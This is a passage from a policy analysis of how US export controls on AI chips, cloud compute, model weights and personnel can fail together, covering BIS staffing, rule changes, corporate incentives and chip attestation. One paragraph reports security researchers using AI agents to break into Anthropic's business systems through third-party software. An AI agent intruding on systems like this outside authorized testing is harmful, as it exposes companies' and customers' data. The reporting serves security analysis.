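BIS does little to anticipate such gaps. It last wrote a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), officials told GAO auditors that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next budget. Commerce agreed in 2025 that it should have a long-term plan, but told GAO in December that it did not intend to respond further.

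### The licensing backlog

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, down from nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023, while the average processing time rose from 38 days to 62. Warren and the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) use that comparison to show decline, but they omit 2024, when the average was already 60 days, according to BIS. Nearly all of the increase therefore came before the present administration took office, and the staff losses of 2025 cannot explain it.

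This average can miss delays in 2025 because it counts only applications that BIS has decided. The US-China Business Council heard from exporters whose applications had been pending for one to two years. Most of those surveyed said that comparable applications used to take one to three months. Only 30% thought that BIS kept to its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for the other agencies involved.

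Chip exporters seem to wait longer than the average applicant. The Semiconductor Industry Association found a mean wait of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also found waits far above the official average of 38 days for 2023, though its sample leans towards semiconductors. Companies that suffer delays have a reason to answer such surveys and to complain. Still, the surveys and the official average can both be right if BIS clears easy cases at the usual speed and leaves hard ones pending.

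BIS's additions to the blacklist fell more sharply, from 465 entries in 2023 to 142 in 2025. When Warren wrote at the end of July 2026, BIS had added none since 9 October 2025.

### Which functions slowed together

The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, and BIS acknowledges that it slowed licence reviews both at Commerce and at partner agencies. The same lapse in funding affected the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which also review export applications and might otherwise have been a defence against trouble at BIS.

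Deemed-export applications probably slowed along with chip applications. Nobody outside BIS can check, because it publishes a single average processing time for all licences. A House bill would require separate figures for each licence type, including deemed exports, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation.

There is less evidence about inspections, because the annual count of end-use checks ends on 30 September, the day before the 2025 shutdown began. The shutdown is good evidence that a single cause can slow several parts of the licensing system, but it provides no evidence about whether it also let more diversion through.

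The longer slowdown of 2025 and 2026 reveals more about which functions are coupled. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* notes that licensing slowed and public engagement fell amid staff turnover and the shutdown. The office that worked with allies on export controls lost all its staff, according to Transport Topics. Training for exporters also slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. That can indirectly weaken the chip and cloud controls, since both rely on companies to recognize suspicious customers.

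Enforcement, by contrast, increased. End-use checks rose from just over 1,440 in fiscal 2024 to 1,840 in fiscal 2025, and indictments and arrests rose from 112 in calendar 2024 to 162 in 2025. The record fits a narrower shared cause that affected licensing, guidance and work with allies but left investigators busier than before. A general collapse across every function of BIS should have reduced these numbers too.

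The 2025 record also cannot show the chip and cloud controls failing together through BIS, because BIS had no general control on remote access at the time. The first real test is now under way. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, which is 17 February 2027. At the 2025 average processing time of 62 days, an operator would have to apply by about 17 December to get an answer in time. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The licensing unit that will handle both sets of applications has just lost a fifth of its staff.

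### Too few people, or decisions from above

The repair test helps distinguish failures caused by a staff shortage from those caused by the decisions of the people in charge. If a shortage is the cause, hiring should fix the problem. If the people in charge require one official to review every file, hiring more licensing officers will only add to that official's backlog.

Some of the slowdown looks like the second kind. Soon after the administration took office, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing, and the pause was still in place in March 2025, according to the Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had since insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Lutnick often demanded the final word. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, many of them routine, and earlier under secretaries rarely looked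 at individual ones.

A person familiar with the agency's operations disputed much of this, calling the account of Lutnick's involvement false, denying that closer oversight had caused a backlog, and pointing to the shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. The fall in applications accounts for much of the drop in licences processed, but it doesn't explain why some applications wait for years, since fewer applications should have shortened the queue. The reporting rests on more than 20 anonymous sources, some of whom may have left on bad terms.

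The lack of additions to the Entity List is harder to blame on staffing. In her letter for the Senate Banking Committee's oversight work, Warren cited reports that the administration had blocked BIS from adding more than a hundred companies that officials had flagged as security risks. If those reports are right, the staff did their work and were overruled. Warren also asked whether reduced staffing was the reason for longer licensing times and whether Kessler was reviewing applications personally.

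Former officials make a similar complaint about enforcement. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, published in November 2026, some allege "micromanaging" and failures to act on evidence of smuggling. If the allegations are true, several hundred new agents would help less than the budget request suggests.

Close personal control by two officials is a coupling factor even when they make no bad decisions, because anything that takes up their time can delay work on chips, data centres and foreign staff together. For example, Bloomberg reported that the war in Iran had drawn top officials' attention away from technology exports since late February 2026.

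### One shortage, opposite effects

A licence requirement blocks an export until somebody approves it, so a slow licensing office makes a control stricter. Chips stay in the warehouse, and a foreign engineer waiting for a deemed-export licence cannot see the controlled technology. An overworked enforcement office weakens a control, because more smuggling goes unnoticed. Counting every problem at BIS as a control failure would therefore overstate how often the controls fail together.

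| Trouble at BIS | Chip control | Cloud control | Personnel control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow licensing | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter |
| Slow rule-writing | Loopholes stay open | Loopholes stay open | Loopholes stay open |
| Outdated Entity List | Weaker | Weaker | Little change |
| Too few investigators | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |

The effects can be hard to separate because the licensing unit also writes rules. If it loses staff, it may both delay lawful sales and leave open a gap in the rules that smugglers can use. Until November 2026, for example, an exporter could send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so slow licensing gave no protection there. Exporters who lose business while waiting for licences are also more likely to lobby for exemptions, and buyers who cannot get chips lawfully may turn to unlawful suppliers.

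The 2027 request would do much more for enforcement than for licensing, an imbalance that Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes. Even the 38 new engineers would support investigations. This is the right priority for someone worried about diversion, because the shortage of investigators weakens three controls at once. But a shortage of engineers could become the next bottleneck. In its 2026 request, BIS said it needed at least 19 more engineers to keep up with 193 additional agents.

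### Kessler's defence, and what BIS does not run

Kessler told Congress that enforcement was stronger than ever. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 BIS had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. It had also helped obtain an indictment of three people in a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

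Penalties are a poor measure of how well a control works, though, because a few cases dominate the totals. A settlement with the software company Cadence made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. Another settlement, $252 million with Applied Materials, is more than double the 2025 total. Large fines may well deter other companies, but they show little about smugglers who haven't been caught, and the cases behind them need not involve AI. The people BIS lists as convicted in fiscal 2025 include some who trafficked firearms and narcotics. The rise in end-use checks and indictments is better evidence for Kessler's case.

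In the same testimony, Kessler describes enforcement resources as "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than officials can handle, and argues that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The caseload figures support the claim of a shortage, though an official asking for money has reason to stress one.

Other agencies provide some backup, but they are not fully independent of BIS. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations pursue export cases with lighter caseloads, and the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute. BIS was only one of the lead investigators in the server case. However, BIS agents work from FBI offices in 14 cities, and prosecutors who charge someone with exporting without a licence must show that the item needed one, which is a question for BIS's specialists. The departments that help to review licences also depend on BIS for information. GAO found that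 they lacked ready access to all the relevant files, and that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

The personnel control depends less on BIS because visa decisions and employers' own vetting also support it, and BIS's role there is mainly to regulate deemed exports. The weight control hardly depends on BIS. If BIS broke down completely, AI companies' security staff would still be in place, but the chip and cloud controls would be weaker, so those staff would have to provide most of the protection themselves.

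## Legal and political decisions that change several controls at once

Even with twice the staff, BIS would enforce whatever rules its superiors gave it, and a few people can change those rules within days. The chip and cloud controls, deemed-export licences and orders to single AI companies all rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations BIS issues under it. The Act exempts these rules from the usual public notice, comment period and delay before taking effect. For example, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of a rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. Officials filed it on a Thursday afternoon in November, and it took effect the following Monday.

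Under Secretary Kessler signed that document. Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the June 2026 order to Anthropic and the letter that ended it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access. All these officials answer to the president, so one White House decision can affect every control that depends on export law.

A change in export policy can remove most of the chip and cloud controls but only part of the model-weight and personnel controls, because much of the protection for weights and know-how lies outside export law.

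The order to Anthropic did briefly link those other two controls. Khawam recounts that the company switched the models off for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both exports and deemed exports. That decision restored access for foreign customers and Anthropic's foreign staff.

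One court ruling would not necessarily invalidate every control issued under the same statute. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had long held that no export takes place when foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it. The order to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that view. The November rule mostly avoids the conflict because it regulates the chips based on what the buyer will use them for. A court that upheld the older view might strike down another order like the one in June and leave most of the cloud control in force.

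### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered chips, data centres and model weights in one document. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before a new president took office. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter hostile to the rule, describes three tiers: close allies could buy freely, China and other embargoed countries were barred, and more than 120 countries in between faced national caps.

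The rule let companies build data centres abroad under special authorizations that came with security standards and quotas. It also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. King & Spalding explain that this requirement also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology. Part of the weight control's legal reach therefore depended on which chips the developer had used.

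The main compliance deadline was mid-May 2025, 120 days after publication, and some data-centre security requirements applied only from January 2026, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. That one decision caused all three parts of the rule to lapse before any of them had stopped anyone.

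The text stayed in the regulations until 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* removed it and created the new cloud control. Morrison Foerster and Gayed list which parts the rule removed and kept.

| Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | From May 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide chip licence, with country tiers and caps | On the books, unenforced | Deleted; BIS restored older licence requirements for certain groups of countries and added five countries |
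| Authorizations for data centres abroad | On the books, unenforced | Deleted; a different licence now covers data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| Licence for unpublished model weights | On the books, unenforced | Deleted, with no replacement |
| Licence exception for chip manufacturing | Status unclear | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of American rules over foreign-made advanced chips | Status unclear | Kept |

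There is no longer a general export control on model weights. Gayed notes that BIS removed the definition of "model weights" from the regulations. The government can still send an order to a single company, as it did in June, but each order needs a new decision. Losing the general control made little practical difference in 2025 because AI companies' own security was already protecting the weights. But it removed a legal requirement that would have applied to all of those companies, including any that might neglect security.

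Nobody can know whether a separate rule on model weights would have survived, but the new administration would have had to decide on it separately from the chip caps that had angered allies.

The withdrawal also weakened a chip control the government meant to keep. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. After the May 2025 announcement, some in the industry were unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In her Senate Banking Committee letter of July 2026, Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that Beijing might have obtained thousands of advanced chips through an oversight. The confusion is well documented, but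 the number of chips is uncertain.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The main new requirement is that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a group of more than twenty that includes China. The requirement depends on where the customer is based, so it also covers a data centre in Norway that serves a Chinese company. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the targets as data centres in those countries.

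"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres linked to share work count together towards the threshold. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived, in which case the operator may need the licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.

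This threshold works better against developers who train a frontier model than against those who run stolen weights. Training a frontier model takes far more than 760 such chips, and the work is difficult to split among unconnected data centres. Running a finished model is easier to split up, so a developer with stolen weights could rent a few hundred chips in each of several unrelated places and might never trigger the requirement.

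The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The same chips can also run a chatbot, so somebody has to check what the customer uses them for.

BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk of diversion there. American-owned buyers are exempt only if the exporter files reports. Reporting began on 1 December, according to Gayed. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and other penalties.

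The last change affects foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is based in a place to which AI chip exports need a licence. This makes it harder for a barred company to order its own AI chips from a foreign factory by describing them as something else.

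BIS calls the data-centre licence a "logical extension" of the controls on physical chips, because remote access to chips can help a foreign military or intelligence service just as owning them can. The rule followed reports that Nvidia chips sold to Megaspeed may have reached China. Gayed calls the same document one of the largest deregulatory reversals in technology policy. Both descriptions have some basis, because the government tightened the working controls on chips and computing power while deleting a wider scheme that it had never enforced.

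One rule now contains both the chip and cloud controls, and both depend on the same list of chips, the same group of countries and the same test of where a company has its headquarters. A front company that hides its Chinese parent can therefore evade both, and a looser definition of "headquarters" would weaken both.

If the government suspended the November rule, the general cloud control would disappear, since nothing else restricts rentals in the same way. The chip control would probably lose the licences for the five added countries but keep the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries, which is set out separately in the regulations. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider challenging the threshold and how the rule adds up linked data centres.

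### Bargaining over export controls

Trade talks can loosen controls that are working well. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. Without this rule, a blacklisted company can buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not listed. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 for a year and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. In the extension notice, it cited legal authority but gave no policy reason.

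As its part of the bargain, China extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It did the same for separate measures against 11 American entities, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). Beijing tied both steps to trade talks held in New York and Washington that September. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) likewise treats the American extension as part of the truce.

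The suspension of the Affiliates Rule weakens the chip control, and it also weakens the cloud control wherever data centres screen customers against the blacklist. Warren argues that it lets listed companies evade controls through firms they partly own. The effect is probably smaller for AI chips than for other goods, because a Chinese-owned subsidiary needs a licence for those chips anyway. The rule would add most where ownership is divided and the ultimate parent is unclear. It has little effect on how AI companies secure their weights or vet their staff.

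The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China relaxed the chip control but added a small cloud control, because BIS requires the buyer in each approved sale to screen remote users. The rule came two months after BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, but timing alone does not show that the H200 rule was a concession to Beijing.

In 2026, BIS also changed the status of the United Arab Emirates under its regulations. According to Warren, this let the Emirati AI company G42 obtain advanced chips without a licence, despite reported concerns about diversion to China. Warren, who opposes the decision, also points to Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures, though these do not prove a motive. BIS says its general aim is to promote the worldwide use of American technology for legitimate purposes, which is also the usual argument for selling chips to a friendly state.

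The change removed a check on chips entering the Emirates and the chance to attach conditions about remote users. Since November the worldwide data-centre rule has restored part of the cloud control there. An Emirati operator that rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies may now need a licence even if it bought its chips without one. But BIS knows less in advance about who will use the chips, because it no longer reviews an application for each sale.

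| Decision | Chip control | Cloud control | Weight control | Personnel control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | Planned limits lost; older rule in doubt | Planned limits lost | Planned licence lost | No direct change |
| Affiliates Rule suspended, November 2025 | Weaker | Weaker where operators screen against the blacklist | No direct change | Little change |
| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Weaker | Stricter for the chips sold | No direct change | No direct change |
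| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | No direct change | No direct change | Stricter for 18 days | Stricter for 18 days |
| Emirati status, 2026 | Weaker | Weaker; partly restored in November | No direct change | No direct change |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Stricter | Stricter | Unused licence deleted | No direct change |

Chip and cloud controls usually change together. The control on model weights changed with them only when the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. But a policy change that doesn't affect company security can still matter to a company whose weights are worth stealing, because it may give a thief the chips to run them.

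Six decisions are too few for a reliable correlation, but they show that the trade truce has not loosened every control. BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule on 9 November 2026 and ten days later issued the remote-access rule, whose main target was China. A larger bargain could still cover both controls, but so far the government has been willing to trade some restrictions while tightening others.

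### Policy or failure?

Supporters of these decisions could object that a government has not failed when it chooses to relax its own rule. Export controls serve broader goals, and officials may judge that sales to China keep American companies ahead, or that a truce matters more than a blacklist. Gayed argues that the AI Diffusion Rule drove allied governments towards suppliers outside the United States. If so, keeping the rule might have weakened American influence over chips. Counting every relaxation as a failure also makes the strictest policy look like the best one.

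That is a fair objection to using a count of failures to judge the government, but it is less helpful to someone who depends on the control. The head of security at an AI company may be relying, as a second line of defence, on anyone who steals the model weights lacking the chips to run them. If the thief can buy the chips lawfully, that defence is gone, however good the reasons for allowing the sale.

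With the illustrative figures used earlier, the stolen-weights route opens with probability 0.019 if the controls fail independently. If the government licenses enough chips to run the model, only the weight control remains, and the probability rises about fivefold to 0.1, although the company's own security has not changed. The real increase would be smaller, because Chinese companies already have chips that could run a stolen model.

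A deliberate relaxation differs from a breach in ways that help anyone relying on the control. The government usually announces it and can attach conditions, and relaxation may also reduce smuggling. The government may later reverse it, but if BIS stops granting licences next year, the chips it has already approved will still be in China.

Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule left companies unsure whether the 2023 chip rule still applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. This confusion was not part of any announced policy, so it counts as a failure even for someone who agreed with every reason for dropping the Diffusion Rule.

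People who share the government's new aim can reasonably decide not to count its intended relaxations as failures, but an AI company deciding how much to spend on security still has to account for them. It will often have a date to plan around. For example, the Affiliates Rule returns on 10 January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again, which it could do with four days' notice, judging by what it did in November.

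## Firms and technology that serve several controls

Companies do most of the daily work of applying the rules that officials write, and a few companies now do this for several controls at once. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents them to customers, builds frontier models and stores the weights. A bad decision or a break-in at Google could therefore weaken more than one control. How far the damage would spread depends on what those activities share, which may be a profit motive, a set of records or a login system.

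### Who runs what in late 2026

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each sell cloud computing, design some of their own AI chips and build their own models. They also buy chips from Nvidia and run models for other developers. Nvidia began with chips and now also finances companies that use them.

| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Stakes in other AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own (TPU); buys Nvidia's | Google Cloud | Builds Gemini; hosts Claude | 13.4% of Anthropic |
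| Amazon | Designs its own (Trainium); buys Nvidia's | Amazon Web Services | Builds Nova; hosts Claude | 14.6% of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Designs its own (Maia); buys Nvidia's | Azure | Builds the MAI models; hosts OpenAI's | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; shares in Anthropic |
| Nvidia | Sells to all three and to smaller clouds | Finances smaller clouds | Builds Nemotron | Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic |

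The Anthropic percentages date from 19 November 2026, when the company listed on the Nasdaq. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, takes them from the final prospectus, where Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The figure for Microsoft's share of OpenAI is a year old, and later fundraising may have diluted that share.

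Supply contracts probably matter more than the shares. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds $44.9 billion for Microsoft. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which helps Google develop its chips, is financing Anthropic's chip rent. It also reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets.

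Anthropic has to load Claude's weights onto servers in other companies' data centres to train and run it on rented chips. Many customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts. According to Lichtenberg, these sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. One cloud company may therefore supply the building, the servers and the customer's login.

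Nvidia's investments have grown even faster. It put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months, nearly twelve times the amount in the same period a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Nvidia has also committed $32 billion to neoclouds, the smaller firms that buy its chips and rent them out, and guaranteed $118 billion of credit. Most of the guarantees support one project in Ohio, where chips are unlikely to be diverted. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. Companies also keep unpublished models there, so after the purchase the leading chip seller would also store model weights.

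Some of these links have little effect on security. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and the seven co-founders keep control, so neither cloud company can use its stake to change how Anthropic protects its weights. Hosting affects security more, because the host's technicians maintain the machines.

### Profiting from a customer one ought to refuse

The government relies on chip sellers and cloud companies to turn away suspicious customers, but these firms lose money whenever they do. Their shared incentive to accept such customers is a coupling factor for the chip and cloud controls.

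Both controls also depend heavily on what the seller knows, which could reward a seller for asking few questions. BIS tries to prevent this by warning in its guidance that a seller who goes ahead despite an unexplained warning sign may count as having known about the violation, and that deliberate ignorance can increase the penalty. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the guidance in a Senate Banking Committee letter to Nvidia dated 1 June 2026.

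Fines alone are unlikely to outweigh the profits. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. At that rate, it takes about six hours to bring in $324 million, the total of all BIS penalties for 2025. Prosecution, the loss of export licences and personal disgrace may deter executives more. *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November and left the board of the company he had founded. He resigned amid scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

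Warren's letter asks, in effect, whether anyone other than Nvidia's management checks its compliance. She put four questions to the general counsel and the head of the board's audit committee:

- Did the audit committee agree that the diversion of Nvidia products worth billions of dollars was a material risk?
- Had it reviewed customer checks and monitoring after the Supermicro indictment?
- Had it commissioned any independent evaluation of the compliance programme?
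- What records had it seen to support executives' claims that there was "no evidence" of diversion?

The second question refers to a criminal case from March 2026. Prosecutors accused three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, of conspiring to send about $510 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia products to China. Nvidia still listed Supermicro as a partner when Warren wrote. Dropping a large customer would have been expensive for Nvidia, but the listing is not evidence that Nvidia did anything wrong, since the charges are against individuals.

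On 17 November, Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. Its trade-compliance and national-security teams now report to the committee as well as to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. President Trump called it a good idea, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia establishes committee to oversee national security after Jensen Huang's departure* (2026). The change somewhat weakens the link between compliance and sales incentives, because compliance staff can now take a problem to directors who do not run sales. But those directors still answer to shareholders, and the outside experts will advise the committee rather than audit the company for the public.

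Nvidia's investments could strengthen the coupling. If Nvidia has invested in a neocloud, bad news about that neocloud's customers threatens both future chip sales and the investment. James Kisner, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, calls the company "double exposed" to a slowdown in AI spending. Kisner was talking about financial risk, but a slowdown could also be a shared cause of failure in chip and cloud controls. Neoclouds would have idle servers and debts to pay while Nvidia had unsold chips, so both would have more reason to accept doubtful customers at the same time.

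A firm loses little revenue by refusing a customer in a boom, because another buyer is waiting. Demand for AI chips was very strong in 2025 and 2026, so the record from those years may understate how much the incentive would weaken the two controls in a slump.

A cloud company that profits from careless rentals can still have a financial reason to protect the model weights it stores. At the listing price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion, and the theft of Claude's weights could sharply reduce that value. The profit motive therefore links the chip and cloud controls, but it gives little reason to expect the weight control to fail with them unless a company under financial pressure cuts its security budget.

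### Relying on the vendor's records

Officials rely on the exporter's records for the chip control and on the data-centre operator's records for the cloud control, but these records may not be independent. The operator may have passed the exporter's checks by naming the same customers that appear in its own records. If a front company deceives the exporter, the exporter can repeat the false information in its licence application, and the government can then rely on it when assessing the data centre.

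When Google rents out its own chips, only Google holds the records. Those records are probably more complete than a chain of invoices, but they can't be checked against another company's.

Nvidia's work with DeepSeek shows what can happen when the seller and the government have the same incomplete information. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, surprised the industry in early 2025 with models that rivalled leading American ones but had needed far less computing power. A year later John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about documents Nvidia had given the committee (Moolenaar 2026). In them, Nvidia staff describe helping DeepSeek train more efficiently through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware".

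According to an internal Nvidia report, the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, or about 57 days on the cluster of 2,048 chips that DeepSeek has described. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market and sold it there lawfully until the United States restricted it in 2023. Nvidia supplied both the chips and some of the know-how for using them well, which links the chip control to the personnel control. A limit on chips holds a developer back less with every gain in efficiency.

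Moolenaar does not say that the help was illegal. DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist in 2024, and no public information identified it as a military supplier, so Nvidia treated it as an ordinary civilian customer. Evidence that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's models came later, partly from Chinese procurement records. A check against American blacklists would have cleared DeepSeek for a chip sale, a cloud contract or a visit from Nvidia's engineers.

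It is less certain how much the help mattered. Staff who write internal reports have a reason to exaggerate their contribution, and DeepSeek's engineers have published many optimizations of their own. The quoted documents show that Nvidia was involved, but they are not enough to support Moolenaar's claim that Nvidia "enabled" DeepSeek to reach frontier performance.

Nvidia replied in The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its military, and that it would make no sense for the military to depend on American technology. This addresses the military's need for chips but not the engineering help Nvidia gave DeepSeek. Moolenaar answers such assurances by arguing that the rule on H200 sales requires exporters to certify that no military user will get the chips, and Nvidia had been unable to make that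 judgement about DeepSeek. He wants the rule strictly enforced even if that ends H200 sales to China.

The same dependence appears in the dispute over smuggling. In November 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Warren contrasts this with several prosecutions and with Culper Research's claim that Nvidia earned more than 20% of its computing revenue in its 2026 financial year from China, through smuggling and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Culper is a short seller, which profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so its estimate needs independent support. The prosecutions are stronger evidence, and officials who had relied on Huang's assurance would have had little reason to look for such cases.

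Congress learned about the help to DeepSeek at least a year later, from the files of the seller, Nvidia. The procurement records came from the buyers and did not depend on Nvidia's cooperation. A control that can draw on sources independent of the seller is less likely to fail because of a seller's mistake.

### One login system for customers and weights

In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at more than 20 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was among the victims. Microsoft had created the key for consumer accounts, but a flaw caused its systems to accept it for business and government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. A federal review board later concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it.

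The root cause in that case was a stolen key, and the coupling factor was a login system that accepted the key for two groups of accounts. Nobody has reported a theft of model weights from it. But if a cloud company used one such system for both its customers and the staff who can reach stored weights, a stolen key could put both the cloud and weight controls at risk.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, propose a strict test for systems that are supposed to back each other up. They do not count a component as independent if it shares its "identity root", the source on which all its logins ultimately depend, with the system it is meant to check. An organization chart would not reveal this shared dependency, because the weights team and the customer-accounts team may report to different executives and still log in through the same server.

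A stolen key would probably affect the model-weight and cloud controls differently. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, but someone who misuses customer accounts to rent hundreds of chips has to keep doing so for weeks, and the bills or missing capacity are likely to attract attention. One stolen key could therefore give a thief the weights without causing a lasting failure of the cloud control.

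Outside software suppliers can create a similar link. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in October 2026. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but said the intrusion did not reach model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

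According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and shut off the access the same day. On Anthropic's account, the boundary between office systems and weights held. This is some evidence against a strong operations coupling at that company, but the researchers were not trying to steal a model, and a spy with months to work might have gone further.

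The break-in may matter more for personnel controls. Salaries, job offers and private messages would help a foreign recruiter choose whom to approach, so a hostile intelligence service that stole similar data could use it to recruit an employee and obtain the model weights through that person instead of through a network.

### How attestation works

Technology could let regulators rely less on what sellers tell them. The main candidate is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement, which others can verify, about its identity and the software it runs. The details vary between manufacturers, but the usual steps are these.

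1. In the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that should never leave it. The manufacturer then uses a master key of its own to sign a certificate for the matching public key, which vouches that the chip is genuine.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware, the basic software that controls it. Any change to the firmware changes the fingerprint.
3. Someone who wants to check the chip sends it a random number, so that an old answer will not work.
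4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key, and returns them with its certificate.
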